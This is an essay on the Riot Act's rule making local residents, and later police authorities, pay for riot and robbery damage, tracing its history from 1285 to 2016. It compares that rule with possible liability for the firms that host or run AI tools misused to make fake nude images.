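# Making neighbours pay for riot damage, and making hosts pay for the misuse of AI tools

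## The Riot Act's damages rule and the parties to an AI misuse case

Section 6 of the Riot Act, which the British Parliament passed in 1715, made the residents of a district pay for buildings that rioters pulled down there, even if the residents had nothing to do with the riot. Judges later said that the charge gave residents a reason to stop riots. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that hosts or runs an AI tool. If the firm had to pay whenever someone used the tool to hurt another person, it would have a reason to watch for misuse and stop it.

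### What section 6 provided

*The Riot Act* is mostly a criminal statute. If twelve or more people gathered riotously, an official could read a proclamation ordering them to leave, and those who stayed together for an hour afterwards committed a felony punishable by death. Rioters who pulled down certain buildings, or began to, also faced death. Section 6 dealt with the building owner's losses. It covered churches and chapels, the registered meeting places of Protestants outside the Church of England, houses, barns, stables and other outbuildings, whether rioters had destroyed them completely or only in part. It did not compensate people whom the rioters had injured.

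The owner first sued in one of the royal courts at Westminster. The owner could name as defendants any two or more residents of the hundred, the district in which the building stood, without having to show that they had done anything wrong or neglected anything. The Act also barred several old ways of delaying or escaping trial, such as "wager of law", by which a defendant could defeat a claim by swearing an oath and bringing others to swear in support. An owner who won could ask the authorities to raise the money from all the residents. A local magistrate and the constables collected it, using a procedure that an Elizabethan statute had set up for victims of robbery.

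The two defendants therefore represented the other inhabitants of the hundred, and the levy spread the loss among them all. Suppose that rioters did £200 of damage to a house in a hundred with 800 households, and that the levy fell equally. Each household would owe five shillings, a tiny fraction of the owner's loss and perhaps too little to make a cautious person face a crowd.

Some cities, including London, York and Bristol, were counties in their own right and belonged to no hundred. In those cities, the owner sued two residents, and magistrates raised the levy from the inhabitants. For a church, the rector, vicar or curate brought the claim and held the money in trust for rebuilding. In Scotland, the claim was against the county or borough itself.

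Section 6 did not excuse residents who had tried and failed to stop the riot. In *The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime v Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance Co*, a UK Supreme Court judgment on the London riots of 2011, Lord Hodge (2016) calls the hundred's liability strict. He contrasts it with the older law on robbery, which excused a hundred if it caught the offender. He also reports Chief Justice Lord Mansfield's explanation in 1776 that the charge was meant to induce residents to prevent or suppress riots. Hodge mentions another possible motive, which is that Parliament may have wanted to leave the victim with somebody to sue, because the Act punished rioters with death and the Crown took a felon's property.

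Residents had some means of acting against a riot. Officials could command any subject "of age and ability" to help them seize rioters who stayed past the hour, and the Act protected these helpers from the law if they killed or hurt a rioter in the attempt. Parliament also required officials to read the Act aloud at every quarter session, the regular sitting of a county's magistrates. The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, printed the text. A resident who took any interest in public business had a fair chance of learning about the charge for riot damage before a riot happened.

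### Why the Act has two dates

Lawyers tend to date the Act to 1714, and many historians to 1715. The king gave his assent on 20 July 1715, and the Act applied to riots from 1 August. But the custom was to cite a statute by the year its session of Parliament began. This session opened on 17 March 1715 by modern reckoning, which was still 1714 in law because the English legal year then started on 25 March.

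Under a rule that went with this custom, an act that named no starting date took effect from the first day of the session, months before anyone could have read it. Parliament abolished the rule in 1793, saying it was liable to produce "great and manifest injustice". The Riot Act did name a starting date, so the two years are only different labels for the same law.

### Hundreds, and a country without police

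A hundred was a division of an English county. By the traditional account, ten families made up a tithing, whose members guaranteed each other's good behaviour, and ten tithings made up a hundred. The real origin of the name is obscure, but it may have referred to a hundred hides, a hide being the land that supported one peasant family. Tenth-century laws mention hundreds, and an ordinance from the middle of that century required the leading men of the district to pursue thieves. The number of hundreds in a county varied a great deal. Devon had 32, while Leicestershire, a little over a third of Devon's size, had six.

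By 1715 the hundred's own court had lost much of its importance, but the hundred still had a chief constable, known boundaries and a long history as a unit of taxation. These made section 6 workable, because a court could tell which hundred a ruined barn stood in and officials knew how to collect money from the people who lived there.

England had no professional police to charge instead. UK Parliament's *Watchmen and constables* says eighteenth-century law enforcement was left entirely to local initiative. Paid night patrols spread through the towns only from the 1730s, as local acts provided for them, and the countryside relied on looser arrangements. London got a full-time, centrally organised force in 1829. Even in 1851, according to UK Parliament's *Metropolitan Police*, England and Wales had only around 13,000 police, and no law yet compelled local authorities to set up a force. When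 Parliament wrote section 6, then, it already expected ordinary residents to help keep the peace, and the section made them pay when they failed to do so.

### The idea behind the rule

Section 6 charges people who did no wrong because they were near enough to the wrongdoers to prevent the harm. Residents hear the rumours before a riot, recognise faces in the crowd, and can fetch a magistrate or turn out to protect a house. A court in Westminster can do none of this. If residents know that they will all pay, each has a small incentive to watch the others and speak up early. Whether the rule prevents riots is a separate question from whether it is fair to a resident who lay ill in bed that night.

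*Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023), a law review article on collective punishment, gives reasons for caution about the second claim. It finds only a few articles that analyse collective liability as a policy tool. According to those articles, collective liability makes group members monitor each other before any wrongdoing and draws out information afterwards that identifies the culprit. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* criticises this literature for being largely informal, relying on assorted and mostly historical examples, and, with few exceptions, ignoring the costs.

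Section 6 is a historical example of this kind, and it fits the claim about monitoring much better than the claim about information. Residents owed the money even if every rioter was hanged, so naming the culprits saved them money only to the extent that hangings discouraged later riots. They could avoid paying for the current riot only by keeping the building standing.

### Who is involved when someone misuses an AI tool

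A riot under the Act involved rioters, an owner and a body of residents. AI misuse usually involves more parties. In an invented example, a man copies an ordinary photograph of a colleague from her social media page, uses an app to turn it into a realistic fake nude, and sends it to people at their workplace. One firm runs the app, another lists it in an app store, and a third rents out the computers it runs on. The app uses an image model that a fourth firm trained for general picture editing.

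The man is the misuser and his colleague is the victim. The firm that runs the app and answers his request is the operator, which laws often call the "deployer". The app store and the computing supplier are hosts, meaning firms that store, list, sell or supply computing for an AI tool that someone else makes or runs. The firm that trained the model is the developer. Anyone who modifies a model is also a developer, so the operator is one too if it retrained the model on nude pictures. Large AI companies often fill several roles, since they train a model and also offer it to the public through their own chatbot.

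| Party | What the party knows | How the party could stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misuser | The whole plan | Leave the picture unmade or unsent |
| Operator | The uploaded photograph, the request and the finished picture | Refuse the request, block nude pictures made from photographs of real people, close the account |
| Host (app store) | The app's description and advertising, and any complaints | Test the app before listing it, or remove it |
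| Host (computing supplier) | Who rents the machines, and any complaints, but usually not what each picture shows | End the contract |
| Developer | The training data and the results of its own tests | Keep nude images out of the training data, train the model to refuse, withdraw access where it still can |
| Victim | Usually nothing until the picture circulates | Complain, which may stop further copies |

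The operator has the most precise control. Its software handles every picture, so it can refuse to make a fake nude and still let another customer remove a lamp post from a holiday photo. If a host instead removes an app that also does ordinary photo editing, lawful users lose it too. Removal may not end the misuse either, because the app can keep working on phones that already have it and the operator can rent machines from someone else.

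A developer's ability to stop misuse depends largely on how it released the model. If it offers the model only through its own service, it can cut the operator off. If it published open weights, anyone can download the model's files and run them without the developer's involvement. The developer can then do little about copies already in circulation, and its main chance to prevent the harm was before release.

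The victim could also sue the misuser, but he may have used a false name, live in another country or own nothing worth taking. Lawyers call a wrongdoer judgment-proof if he is too poor or too hard to find to be made to pay damages. The hanged rioter whose property went to the Crown was judgment-proof too. In both situations the victim bears the loss unless the law makes someone else pay, and the candidates are people or firms close to the harm, such as the neighbours or the AI tool's host.

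### Kinds of liability

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not the payer was careless. Section 6 imposed it on the hundred. In the invented example, it would make the app store pay for the harm caused by the fake nude even if its staff had tested the app thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

Under fault-based liability, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The victim would have to show that a sensible store would have caught the app, perhaps because the app was advertised as able to undress anyone. The store would then have reason to check as much as a court is likely to call reasonable, but little reason to do more.

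Under a notice rule, a host becomes liable only after someone has told it of the harm and it has failed to act. The store would owe nothing for pictures that users made before the first complaint, though the victim's colleagues may already have seen the picture by then. Such a rule rewards a firm for responding promptly to complaints, but not for looking for harm that nobody has reported.

A safe harbour frees a host from liability if the host meets certain conditions. For instance, the law might protect any app store that checks its sellers' identities and bans those who break its rules twice. Lawmakers can combine a safe harbour with other liability rules, and they often make prompt action on complaints one of its conditions. The amount of monitoring a safe harbour produces depends largely on what its conditions require.

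Strict liability for a stranger's wrongdoing is the exception in English law. By the time of the 2016 case, the liability that had once fallen on the hundred had passed to the London police authority. The authority pointed out that under judge-made common law, the police have no duty of care to prevent one person from injuring another. Hodge did not dispute this, though he thought it did not help in interpreting the statute. On that account, a riot victim can claim from the police only because Parliament created the claim. Ordinary negligence law would likewise not readily make an AI host pay on the same terms as a hundred.

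It is unclear whether such liability would lead AI hosts and operators to monitor for misuse. A firm that expects to pay for fake nudes might build better filters, but it might also treat the payments as a cost of business or over-block, refusing lawful uses to avoid liability for unlawful ones. It is also unclear whether the comparison holds, because the parties differ in how much control they have. The residents of a hundred did not raise the mob and had no direct control over it. The app store's position is somewhat like theirs, though it can remove the app. The operator's position is much less like theirs, because its own software made the picture.

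## How statutes and courts made the hundred pay, 1285 to 2016

When Parliament wrote the Riot Act, it adapted the hundred's liability from a 430-year-old rule about highway robbery, and lawmakers kept changing the law until 2016. Most of the changes responded to practical complaints: residents protected local thieves, neighbouring districts ignored a chase, travellers invented robberies, and lawsuits cost more than the damage. Several of these complaints would come up again under a law that charged AI hosts for misuse.

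### A penalty for silence

Edward I's Statute of Winchester of 1285 opens with an explanation of why robbers escaped. Local jurors were responsible for accusing robbers, but they would rather let strangers suffer than accuse men from their own district. Even when the robbers came from elsewhere, the people who sheltered them often lived nearby. Jurors had faced no penalty for keeping quiet, so the king set one to make people speak up "for fear of the pain more than for fear of any Oath". *The Traveller's Guide, and, The Country's Safety*, J. M.'s 1683 handbook for robbed travellers and their lawyers, prints the text.

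The penalty was tied to the hue and cry, a chase that each town had to take up and pass on to the next. If the district failed to produce the robbers within forty days, the residents of the whole hundred had to make good the victim's loss. (J. M.'s commentary gives the original limit as half a year, but the statute as he prints it has forty days.) If a robbery happened on a boundary, the hundreds on both sides paid. Courts later excused the hundred if the robbery happened at night or inside a house, when neighbours were less likely to see it.

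A hundred that knew who the robbers were could avoid the whole charge by handing them over. Encouraging this was the main purpose of the rule in 1285, but the Riot Act later removed the option.

In a letter of November 1293, which J. M. also prints, the king told every sheriff that murders, robberies and arson had become more common since the statute because people did not fully observe it. He ordered the sheriffs to proclaim it again in every hundred, town, fair and market. In 1354 Parliament enacted the rule again, after complaints that robbers were attacking merchants, including foreign ones, more than before. Neither document gives crime figures, and lawmakers tend to describe the problem they face as a growing one. Still, the statutory penalty does not seem to have made residents pursue offenders reliably.

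### The repairs of 1585

By the reign of Elizabeth I, victims were suing hundreds more often, and in 1585 Parliament passed a new act on hue and cry. In the preamble, Parliament explained what was wrong with the incentives, and most of the Act's provisions address one of these problems.

| Complaint in the preamble | Remedy in the Act |
|---|---|
| Residents paid even if they had pursued the robbers as well as anyone could reasonably ask | Catching any one member of a gang freed the hundred, which had previously had to produce them all |
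| People in other hundreds ignored the hue and cry, because they owed nothing if the robbers got away | A hundred that failed to take up the pursuit paid half the damages |
| Victims could recover their money from the hundred, so many made little effort to pursue the robbers | The victim had to alert people living nearby as soon as he conveniently could, swear before a magistrate whether he knew the robbers, and promise to prosecute any he knew |
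| Victims collected from one or a few residents, who had no means of making the others contribute | Magistrates taxed every town and village in the hundred, and constables taxed each resident according to his means |

The second complaint is that a hundred had too little control over whether robbers were caught. A robber on a good horse could soon leave the hundred where he had committed the robbery, and then only people elsewhere could catch him. The old rule gave those people no reason to try. Parliament thought this also emboldened robbers, who could see that one hundred could hardly catch them without its neighbours' help.

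The 1585 Act therefore combined two kinds of liability. The hundred where the robbery happened owed the victim unless someone caught a robber, however hard its residents had tried. Any other hundred owed money only if it had neglected the chase, in which case it had to reimburse the residents of the first hundred for half of what they had paid. The clerk of the peace, a county official, brought the claim against the negligent hundred, and if he died or lost his post, his successor continued the case. Parliament also ruled out token pursuits by requiring men on horseback as well as on foot.

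A law on AI misuse could divide the cost in a similar way. The firm that ran the tool would pay by default, and a computing supplier would contribute only if it had ignored a complaint.

The remedy for the fourth complaint probably weakened the incentive a little. Before 1585, a prosperous resident had reason to fear that the victim would make him pay the whole sum. Afterwards, he could expect to recover most of it from his neighbours. Parliament treated the old arrangement as a hardship and did not discuss whether that fear had made such residents more watchful.

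The oath was meant for whoever had seen the robbers. The 1690 edition of Dalton's *The Country Justice*, a magistrates' manual, explains that if robbers took goods from a servant or a carrier, that person had to swear the oath, not the owner. If he refused, the owner could recover nothing. A servant who had let friends rob him would have had to lie on oath before his master could claim.

### Invented robberies

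A rule that repays robbery victims out of a local tax also gives people a reason to fake a robbery. Wise's *The remarkable tryal of Thomas Chandler* (1751) describes one such case. Chandler, a Londoner who had trained as an attorney's clerk, swore that three men on foot had robbed him of fifteen banknotes, worth £960, on the road to Reading in March 1747. He sued the hundred of Sonning and won a verdict of £975, which the court later set aside on a point of law. Meanwhile he had passed three of the notes in London, and he sold the other twelve in Holland under the name John Smith. His pursuers tracked him through Suffolk to Coventry, where he was keeping an inn. A court at Reading convicted him of perjury in 1750.

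In 1749 Parliament passed *An act for remedying inconveniences which may happen by proceedings in actions*, which let a robbery victim recover no more than £200 unless at least two people had been travelling together and could both attest to the robbery. The Act does not mention any particular fraud, but a lone traveller with Chandler's story could have recovered only about a fifth of what Chandler won.

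The limit left an honest merchant who lost £1,000 while travelling alone to bear £800 of the loss himself, though this gave merchants a reason to travel with others. It also meant that residents had less to lose from the largest robberies. Liability for AI fakes would invite similar frauds, because someone could secretly order a fake of himself and then sue the firm that made it.

Parliament had already used the £200 limit in the Black Act of 1723, which Hodge says was named after poaching gangs who blackened their faces. The Act made hundreds pay up to that amount for maimed cattle, felled trees and burnt barns, even though residents had less power over these crimes than over a robbery in daylight, because men in disguise are hard to identify.

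### Duty and interest in the riot cases

The Riot Act kept the 1585 method of taxing residents but dropped the rule that they didn't have to pay if an offender was caught. To make sure residents heard about this, Parliament ordered the Act to be read every quarter before the county's magistrates and also at every leet, a local court that met much closer to most people's homes.

The Act protected people who helped officials to break up a riot, but only from an hour after the proclamation, and a determined crowd could badly damage a house in that time. A resident who stepped in sooner, or without an official, had the same financial reason to act but could not rely on this protection if he hurt someone.

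Lord Mansfield gave the classic account of the incentive in *Radcliffe v Eden* (1776; spelled "Ratcliffe" in other reports). Sailors had rioted in Liverpool and destroyed a house and its furniture. Mansfield said that residents already had a duty to suppress riots, "which being made their interest too, they are more likely to execute". He called the residents "sureties for one another", meaning that each guaranteed the rest, and traced the idea back to King Alfred.

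Mansfield's second reason was that the law rewarded people who angered rioters by doing their duty. Someone who helps a magistrate to arrest rioters may find the crowd outside his own house the next night. He risks less by helping if he knows that the hundred will pay for the damage. This incentive does not depend on residents fearing the tax, and it is stronger when compensation is generous. Both reasons are a judge's account of the rule's purpose, and whether it worked depends on what residents did when crowds gathered.

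In the Liverpool case the hundred argued that it owed nothing for the furniture, because smashing it was a separate act from damaging the house. The court disagreed. If a falling house had crushed the furniture, the hundred would have had to pay, and Mansfield saw no difference when rioters broke it while pulling the house down.

The issue returned after the Gordon Riots of June 1780, when anti-Catholic crowds wrecked much property in London, including Mansfield's house. Mansfield was present for *Hyde v Cogan And Others* (1781) but gave no opinion. The hundred argued that the court should read the Riot Act narrowly because it was penal, punishing residents as well as rioters. The other judges held that the Act was remedial, meant to repair the victim's loss, and read it broadly.

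One of the judges, Mr Justice Willes, remarked that a London family's furniture could be worth twice as much as the building it stood in. On that estimate, the ruling could triple what residents owed for a single address. It presumably also gave them more reason to prevent riots, but the judges based the decision on the aim of compensating the owner.

By the 1780s some owners had already collected from an insurer, so a hundred could plausibly argue that these owners had no loss left to claim. In *Mason v Sainsbury* (1782), as Hodge recounts, the court allowed the insurer to sue the hundred in the owner's name. Mansfield treated the case "as if the insurers had not paid a farthing". If he had decided otherwise, residents would have owed less whenever a neighbour had bought insurance, and they would have had little financial reason to protect a well-insured street from rioters. A year later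 the court refused to let insurers sue in their own names, but they could still sue in the owner's.

### Factories, small claims and the end of personal risk

According to Hodge, Parliament extended the rule to mills in 1801, to factories and their machinery in 1812, and to colliery equipment in 1816. Residents of a manufacturing district might now have to pay for an employer's broken machines.

Many claims were too small to be worth a lawsuit in London. In 1822 Parliament passed *An Act for altering and amending several Acts*, noting that legal costs often greatly exceeded the damage. Claims of up to £30 went to a special sitting of local magistrates. The owner had a month to notify the high constable, the hundred's chief officer, and then had to post a notice on the church door, or somewhere equally conspicuous, on two Sundays before the hearing. A constable who failed to pass the claim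 on to the magistrates could owe the whole sum himself.

Hodge describes the £30 rule as a bar on suing the hundred, but this is true only of the Westminster courts. Owners could still claim for small losses elsewhere. This matters for the residents' incentive because a riot that breaks forty windows in forty houses can produce forty small claims. If none of the owners had thought a claim worth the cost, residents would have had less reason to prevent that kind of riot.

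The *Remedies Against the Hundred (England) Act 1827* brought the riot rules together and tightened the conditions for claimants. The owner, or the servant in charge of the property, had to go before a magistrate within seven days, name the rioters if he knew them, and promise to prosecute them. He then had three months from the riot to sue, whereas the 1585 Act had given robbery victims a year. The short deadline would have produced names while memories were fresh. The 1827 Act also let residents give evidence for either side despite their financial interest in the result, which was sensible because they were the most likely witnesses.

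The same Act ended the practice of suing individual neighbours. The owner served the claim on the high constable, who could defend it or, if two magistrates approved, let the owner win by default. The county treasurer paid any judgment, and nobody could seize the goods of a resident or the constable to satisfy it. By this point ordinary residents contributed only through their local taxes.

### From the hundred to the police

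By the 1880s England had police forces everywhere and the hundred had little left to do. The Riot (Damages) Act 1886 moved the liability to the police authority, which paid out of the police rate, a local tax. The body that paid for riot damage now had uniformed staff whose job was to stop riots, but neither the officers nor their commanders had to pay compensation themselves.

Under the 1886 Act, an owner's conduct could also reduce his compensation. In fixing the amount, the authority had to consider what precautions he had taken, whether he had provoked the crowd, and whether he had taken part in the riot. A shopkeeper who left his windows unshuttered while a crowd gathered down the road could get less. Hodge calls this power to reduce the award unusual and cites it as one sign that Parliament was not copying the ordinary law of damages.

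The police had to pay for a riot only if it was also "tumultuous". Mr Justice Lyell explained the word in *Dwyer v Metropolitan Police District Receiver* (1967), in a passage that the Court of Appeal's *Bedfordshire Police Authority v Constable* (2009) quotes at length. A gang of more than three had raided a jeweller's shop. The police accepted that the number of robbers made the raid a riot in law, but denied that it was tumultuous. Lyell held that the word required a crowd of considerable size in a state of agitation. He reasoned that the public pays because the authorities failed to deal with a threat that they noticed or should have noticed, and that such a crowd is obvious while a smash-and-grab raid gives no such warning.

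Lyell's limit narrowed the class of events, so that strict liability applied only to the kind of harm that a watchful payer can usually foresee. It was not a test of fault, because the police still owed compensation for a tumultuous riot even if they had done everything right. The limit resembles the old exception for robberies at night.

The approach could be useful for AI hosts. A law might make an app store strictly liable for apps that openly advertise fake nudes, but not for an ordinary photo editor that one customer misused in private. The line between the two would be hard to draw, and the law would reward app makers who kept their advertising vague.

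### Insuring the payer

*Constable* itself was about whether the police could pass the cost on to an insurer. In February 2002 detainees rioted at Yarl's Wood, an immigration detention centre in Bedfordshire, and fire destroyed almost half of it. The judges put the claim at about £32 million in *Yarl's Wood Immigration Ltd and Others v Bedfordshire Police Authority* (2009), a separate Court of Appeal case about whether firms responsible for order at the site could claim at all. The police authority had £2 million of liability insurance and a second layer of £38 million above it. The insurer of the second layer, a syndicate at Lloyd's of London, refused to cover the claim.

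The policy covered sums that the authority was legally liable to pay "as damages". The syndicate argued that riot compensation was instead a charge that Parliament had imposed on the police regardless of wrongdoing. It relied on a 1930s case about a ship, the *Trident*. A French pilot boat had collided with the ship because of a fault in the boat's own steering, and French law made the shipowner pay for the boat's repairs. An English court held that this payment was a cost of using a pilot, not damages.

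The Court of Appeal distinguished the two cases by who had been responsible for preventing the harm. The *Trident*'s owner had never been responsible for the safety of the pilot boat. The police were responsible for order in their area, and the law treated a riot as a breach of that responsibility even if no officer had done anything wrong. Judges had long given the same reason for charging the police, and the hundred before them. Riot compensation was therefore damages, and the insurer had to cover it.

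A riot initially costs a fully insured police authority very little, so its financial incentive to prevent riots depends on the insurer's terms. The insurer could preserve some of that incentive by raising the premium after a riot, making the police bear a share of each loss, or setting conditions about planning and training. The judgment mentions only one such term, a £100 deduction from some claims for damage to buildings that the authority rented. Owners are usually insured too, and since 1886 an owner's insurer had been able to claim in its own name. At Yarl's Wood the operators and their insurers were claiming from a police authority that was also insured, so a good part of the argument was about which insurance company would pay.

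An AI host could also buy insurance, and the effect on how carefully it prevents misuse would depend on how the insurer sets the premium. An insurer that inspects a host's filters first may watch the host more closely than any court does, while one that charges every host the same rate gives a careless host little reason to improve.

### Losses that nobody had to cover

On the night of 8 August 2011, during riots across London, a gang of youths broke into a Sony warehouse in Enfield and burned it down with petrol bombs. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court in 2016, the police authority accepted that it was liable, and only lost rent and profits remained in dispute. The owners and insurers argued that the authority owed everything the rioters would have owed, as Mansfield's idea of sureties seemed to imply. The Court of Appeal had agreed with them.

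Hodge, writing for a unanimous court, disagreed. He accepted that judges had often described the residents as sureties, but he thought the idea could not explain the whole scheme. The riot law confined compensation to buildings and their contents, while the old robbery law had not. The robbery law had also let residents off if they caught the offender, so they were sureties only some of the time. He gave most weight to the wording of the nineteenth-century statutes, which confined compensation to physical damage. He said that a judge's explanation of a statute cannot override the words Parliament used.

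The ruling affects the police's incentive to prevent damage as well as what claimants can recover. The 1886 scheme did not cover injured people or cars parked in the street, and after 2016 it was clear that it did not cover lost profits either. Two firms that kept stock in the Enfield warehouse became insolvent, largely because they were uninsured and could not recover their profits or the full market value of their goods. Fear of paying compensation would give a police authority reason to guard the warehouse, but no extra reason to protect those businesses or anyone standing nearby. Liability for AI misuse would have the same weakness if it covered only losses that are easy to price, since it would exclude humiliation, the main harm from a fake nude.

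Parliament was already replacing the 1886 Act when Hodge gave judgment. The Riot Compensation Act 2016 kept the charge on the local police body and capped each claim at £1 million. The cap protects the police budget from one enormous fire and gives the owners of large buildings a strong reason to insure and guard them. It also leaves the police with only a small financial stake in the largest losses, since they would owe about 3 per cent of a single claim the size of the one at Yarl's Wood.

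## Whether residents and local authorities stopped riots in order to avoid paying

Lord Mansfield expected residents to be more willing to suppress riots if they had to pay for the damage. Many writers on such laws claim this effect without giving an example. A letter or a minute could support the claim by showing that a magistrate called for troops, or that householders agreed to serve as constables, to avoid a tax for the damage. Evidence that riots were rarer or smaller where residents had to pay than in similar places where they did not could also support it.

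Court records are a biased guide to how often residents stopped riots to avoid paying, because a hundred appeared in court only after a riot had done damage. If forty householders turned out with sticks one evening and a crowd went home, nobody sued, and the event may have left no trace. The claims therefore record only the occasions when the incentive failed, and there could be many of them even if the rule usually worked. Lawsuits over AI misuse would have the same bias, because the fakes that a filter blocked would appear only in the firm's own logs.

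### Payments after riots, 1780 to 1830

When the Gordon Riots began in June 1780, Londoners had lived under the rule for sixty-five years, and Mansfield's ruling on the Liverpool furniture four years earlier had increased what they might have to pay. Crowds still destroyed property for several days, until soldiers fired on them. A few neighbours could hardly have stopped crowds that large, however much they stood to pay. The riots are therefore good evidence that the charge was not enough in an extreme case, but we can infer little from them about whether it helped prevent smaller riots, such as one by a crowd of fifty outside a baker's shop.

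In Birmingham in July 1791, crowds attacked the homes and meeting houses of Protestant Dissenters and burned the house of Joseph Priestley, the chemist and minister. Priestley sued the hundred of Hemlingford, and the case went to trial at Warwick in April 1792. The heading of the defence lawyer's printed speech, *The speech of Mr. Hardinge, as counsel for the defendants* (1793), lists two men, Archer and Whately, as Priestley's opponents, so owners were still suing two residents, as the Riot Act allowed. Priestley suspected local magistrates of favouring the crowd. If he was right, they disliked Dissenters more than they minded paying their share of the damages.

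Soldiers ended the Birmingham riots and put down the rising of farm labourers at Littleport and Ely in May 1816. National taxes funded the army, so a district that waited for troops paid little of the cost of restoring order. It still had to pay for whatever the rioters destroyed in the meantime, which gave magistrates a reason to send for help early. But a magistrate who feared for his own house also had reason to do so, and his motive can't be determined from a quick call for troops alone.

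The Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in the Midlands and the North from 1811, were harder for neighbours to stop because they usually came at night and in small groups. Simon Orgill, a lace-maker at Castle Donington in Leicestershire, lost twelve lace frames to them on the night of 10 April 1814. He won £400 from the hundred of West Goscote under an act of 1812 that covered factory "engines". The hundred appealed, and in May 1817 the Court of King's Bench overturned the verdict. Luddite Bicentenary's *2nd May 1817* (2017) reprints *The Times*'s report of the case. Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice, held that "engine" in this act meant something connected with the soil. Orgill's frames did not qualify because workmen could take one apart and move it, though each weighed 600 pounds.

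The residents of West Goscote evidently cared about the money, since they were still contesting a £400 bill three years after the attack. Their lawyer told the court that many similar claims were pending across a large district. A group that expects to pay can save money by preventing the harm or by disputing the claim. Winning in court also reduces what it will owe next time. An AI host with good lawyers would likewise be able to choose between preventing misuse and disputing claims.

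Between 1812 and 1817 residents had reason to fear that they would have to pay for broken frames, and after Orgill's case they no longer did. A fall in the number of attacks after the judgment would not show what effect the rule had, because the main waves of frame-breaking were already over by then.

The Swing disturbances of 1830, in which farm workers across southern England broke threshing machines, are also hard to use as a test. Much of the damage was arson, often committed at night by unknown people. The 1827 Act covered destruction by a riotous crowd but not by a lone arsonist, so neighbours would not have had to pay for many of the fires.

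### Nottingham and Bristol in 1831

In October 1831 the House of Lords rejected a bill to reform Parliament, and protests followed across Britain and Ireland. Ball, in *The defeat of the Second Reform Bill in October 1831*, used newspapers and Home Office letters to count 482 public events connected with reform between October and December. England had 62 of the 65 violent events, or about 0.48 for every 100,000 people. Scotland had one, or 0.04, although Scots held more reform events per head.

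Scotland had the same kind of liability, so liability on its own cannot explain a gap of more than ten to one. Comparing English towns with each other does not help much either, because the same rule applied to all of them.

On 10 October a crowd burned Nottingham Castle, which belonged to the Duke of Newcastle, a well-known opponent of reform. The duke obtained £21,000 in damages in August 1832. The University of Nottingham's *Riots and Reform* describes his papers, which include angry letters from property owners who thought the magistrates had been incompetent. Three men were hanged for burning a mill at nearby Beeston, but no court convicted anyone over the castle.

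Clumber, the duke's country house, seemed likely to be the next target. His son assembled many troops there, and tenants from neighbouring farms and villages, and hid the paintings and silver. Liability gave people a reason to protect both buildings. At Clumber, however, the defenders had warning and the help of soldiers, and the tenants had strong reason to please their landlord. The crowd may never have intended to go there, and the Duke of Wellington, whom Newcastle consulted, thought it would not go so far.

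Bristol's riots at the end of the month were much worse. According to Thomas's *The Bristol Riots* (1974), the city paid over £60,000 for damage to private property alone. If 12,000 households had shared the charge equally, each would have owed £5, or ten weeks' wages for a man earning ten shillings a week. Wealthier ratepayers would have owed far more than this average.

These ratepayers were also unusually sensitive about local taxes. Merchants had quarrelled with the Corporation, the city's self-electing government, over a county rate, and had jointly refused to pay charges they considered unjust. If the prospect of a levy could lead anyone to go out and stop a riot, it should have led these ratepayers to do so.

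The trouble began on Saturday 29 October, when Sir Charles Wetherell arrived, a judge and Member of Parliament who had claimed that Bristol no longer wanted reform. The city had fewer than a hundred regular constables. An under-sheriff estimated that about three hundred extra men would be enough if the constables recruited their friends and neighbours. But respectable citizens refused to serve, and the city hired 119 men many people considered thugs. These men attacked the crowd, which made matters worse.

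On Sunday the rioters burned the Mansion House, the prisons and the bishop's palace. Notices in churches and chapels asked loyal citizens to help, but fewer than two hundred came to the Guildhall, and many left when they found nobody in charge. Merchants and professional men stood among the onlookers, whose shouts encouraged the rioters. On Monday, nearly three thousand people enlisted and order soon returned.

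Thomas attributes this change to the events of Sunday night, especially the attacks on private houses. Fear of the levy also fits the timing, because the bill for private property was growing by the hour. But a family that thought its own house might burn had a much stronger reason to act than its share of the damages. Charles Pinney, the mayor, had already appealed to that motive at the Guildhall on Sunday, when he advised people to go home and look after their own property.

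Monday's events do support one part of the theory, that residents had some power to stop a riot. Major Mackworth, an army officer who helped to restore order, said later that the city's 93 dragoons had no real hope of containing the crowd until most citizens gave up their passive protest. The citizens had withheld their help on Saturday because, in Thomas's view, they despised the Corporation and were content to watch it fail. The charge is based on the assumption that bystanders would like the harm to stop and need only an incentive to act, but many bystanders in Bristol sympathised with the crowd until it attacked houses like theirs.

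The aldermen, who served as magistrates, refused to ride out with the troops, partly because they feared that rioters would recognise them and destroy their ships and warehouses. The prospect of compensation does not seem to have reassured the aldermen, though Mansfield thought it would ease such fears. The Duke of Newcastle waited ten months for his money, and nobody would have had to compensate a merchant for trade he lost if his warehouse burned.

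Before the riot, the magistrates had secretly asked the Home Secretary for soldiers because they could not recruit a dependable civilian force. In the letter that Thomas quotes, Alderman Fripp worries that news of the request might lead people to organise. He does not mention the cost of a riot to ratepayers in the quoted text, though someone might have raised it at this point.

Once the riot began, Pinney and Lieutenant-Colonel Brereton, who commanded the troops, each tried to leave the decision to open fire to the other. Soldiers had killed eleven people in a Bristol riot in 1793, and an officer who fired without a clear order risked a criminal charge. Doing too little was also dangerous. The government prosecuted Pinney for neglect of duty, but a jury acquitted him in 1832. Brereton killed himself during his court-martial, and another court-martial dismissed a captain from the army for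 indecision. Given these personal risks, a share of the levy probably had little influence on what these men did.

Smaller towns sometimes had nobody who could act against rioters. *The Yeovil Riots of October 1831* (Poole, Ball and Drury, 2023) describes a Somerset town of about 6,000 people with no resident magistrate. On 21 October rioters destroyed property there for three hours before meeting any meaningful opposition. A year earlier, an act of Parliament had allowed Yeovil to appoint watchmen and raise a rate for improvements, and the town's head officer had led an unsuccessful ratepayers' revolt against it.

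The revolt points to a general difficulty with charging taxpayers for riot damage. The same people pay for watchmen every year and for the damage if a riot comes, so if they think a riot is unlikely, they may sensibly refuse to pay for watchmen. An AI firm that expects few claims could similarly decide to spend less on safety staff.

### American counties and lynching

American states adopted versions of the English rule in the nineteenth century. Maryland's law of 1835 followed riots in Baltimore in which crowds wrecked the houses of bank directors. A city or county had to pay only if its officials had good reason to expect the riot and the means to prevent it, so the law was closer to fault-based liability than to the Riot Act. Congress rejected a national version, the Sherman amendment, in 1871.

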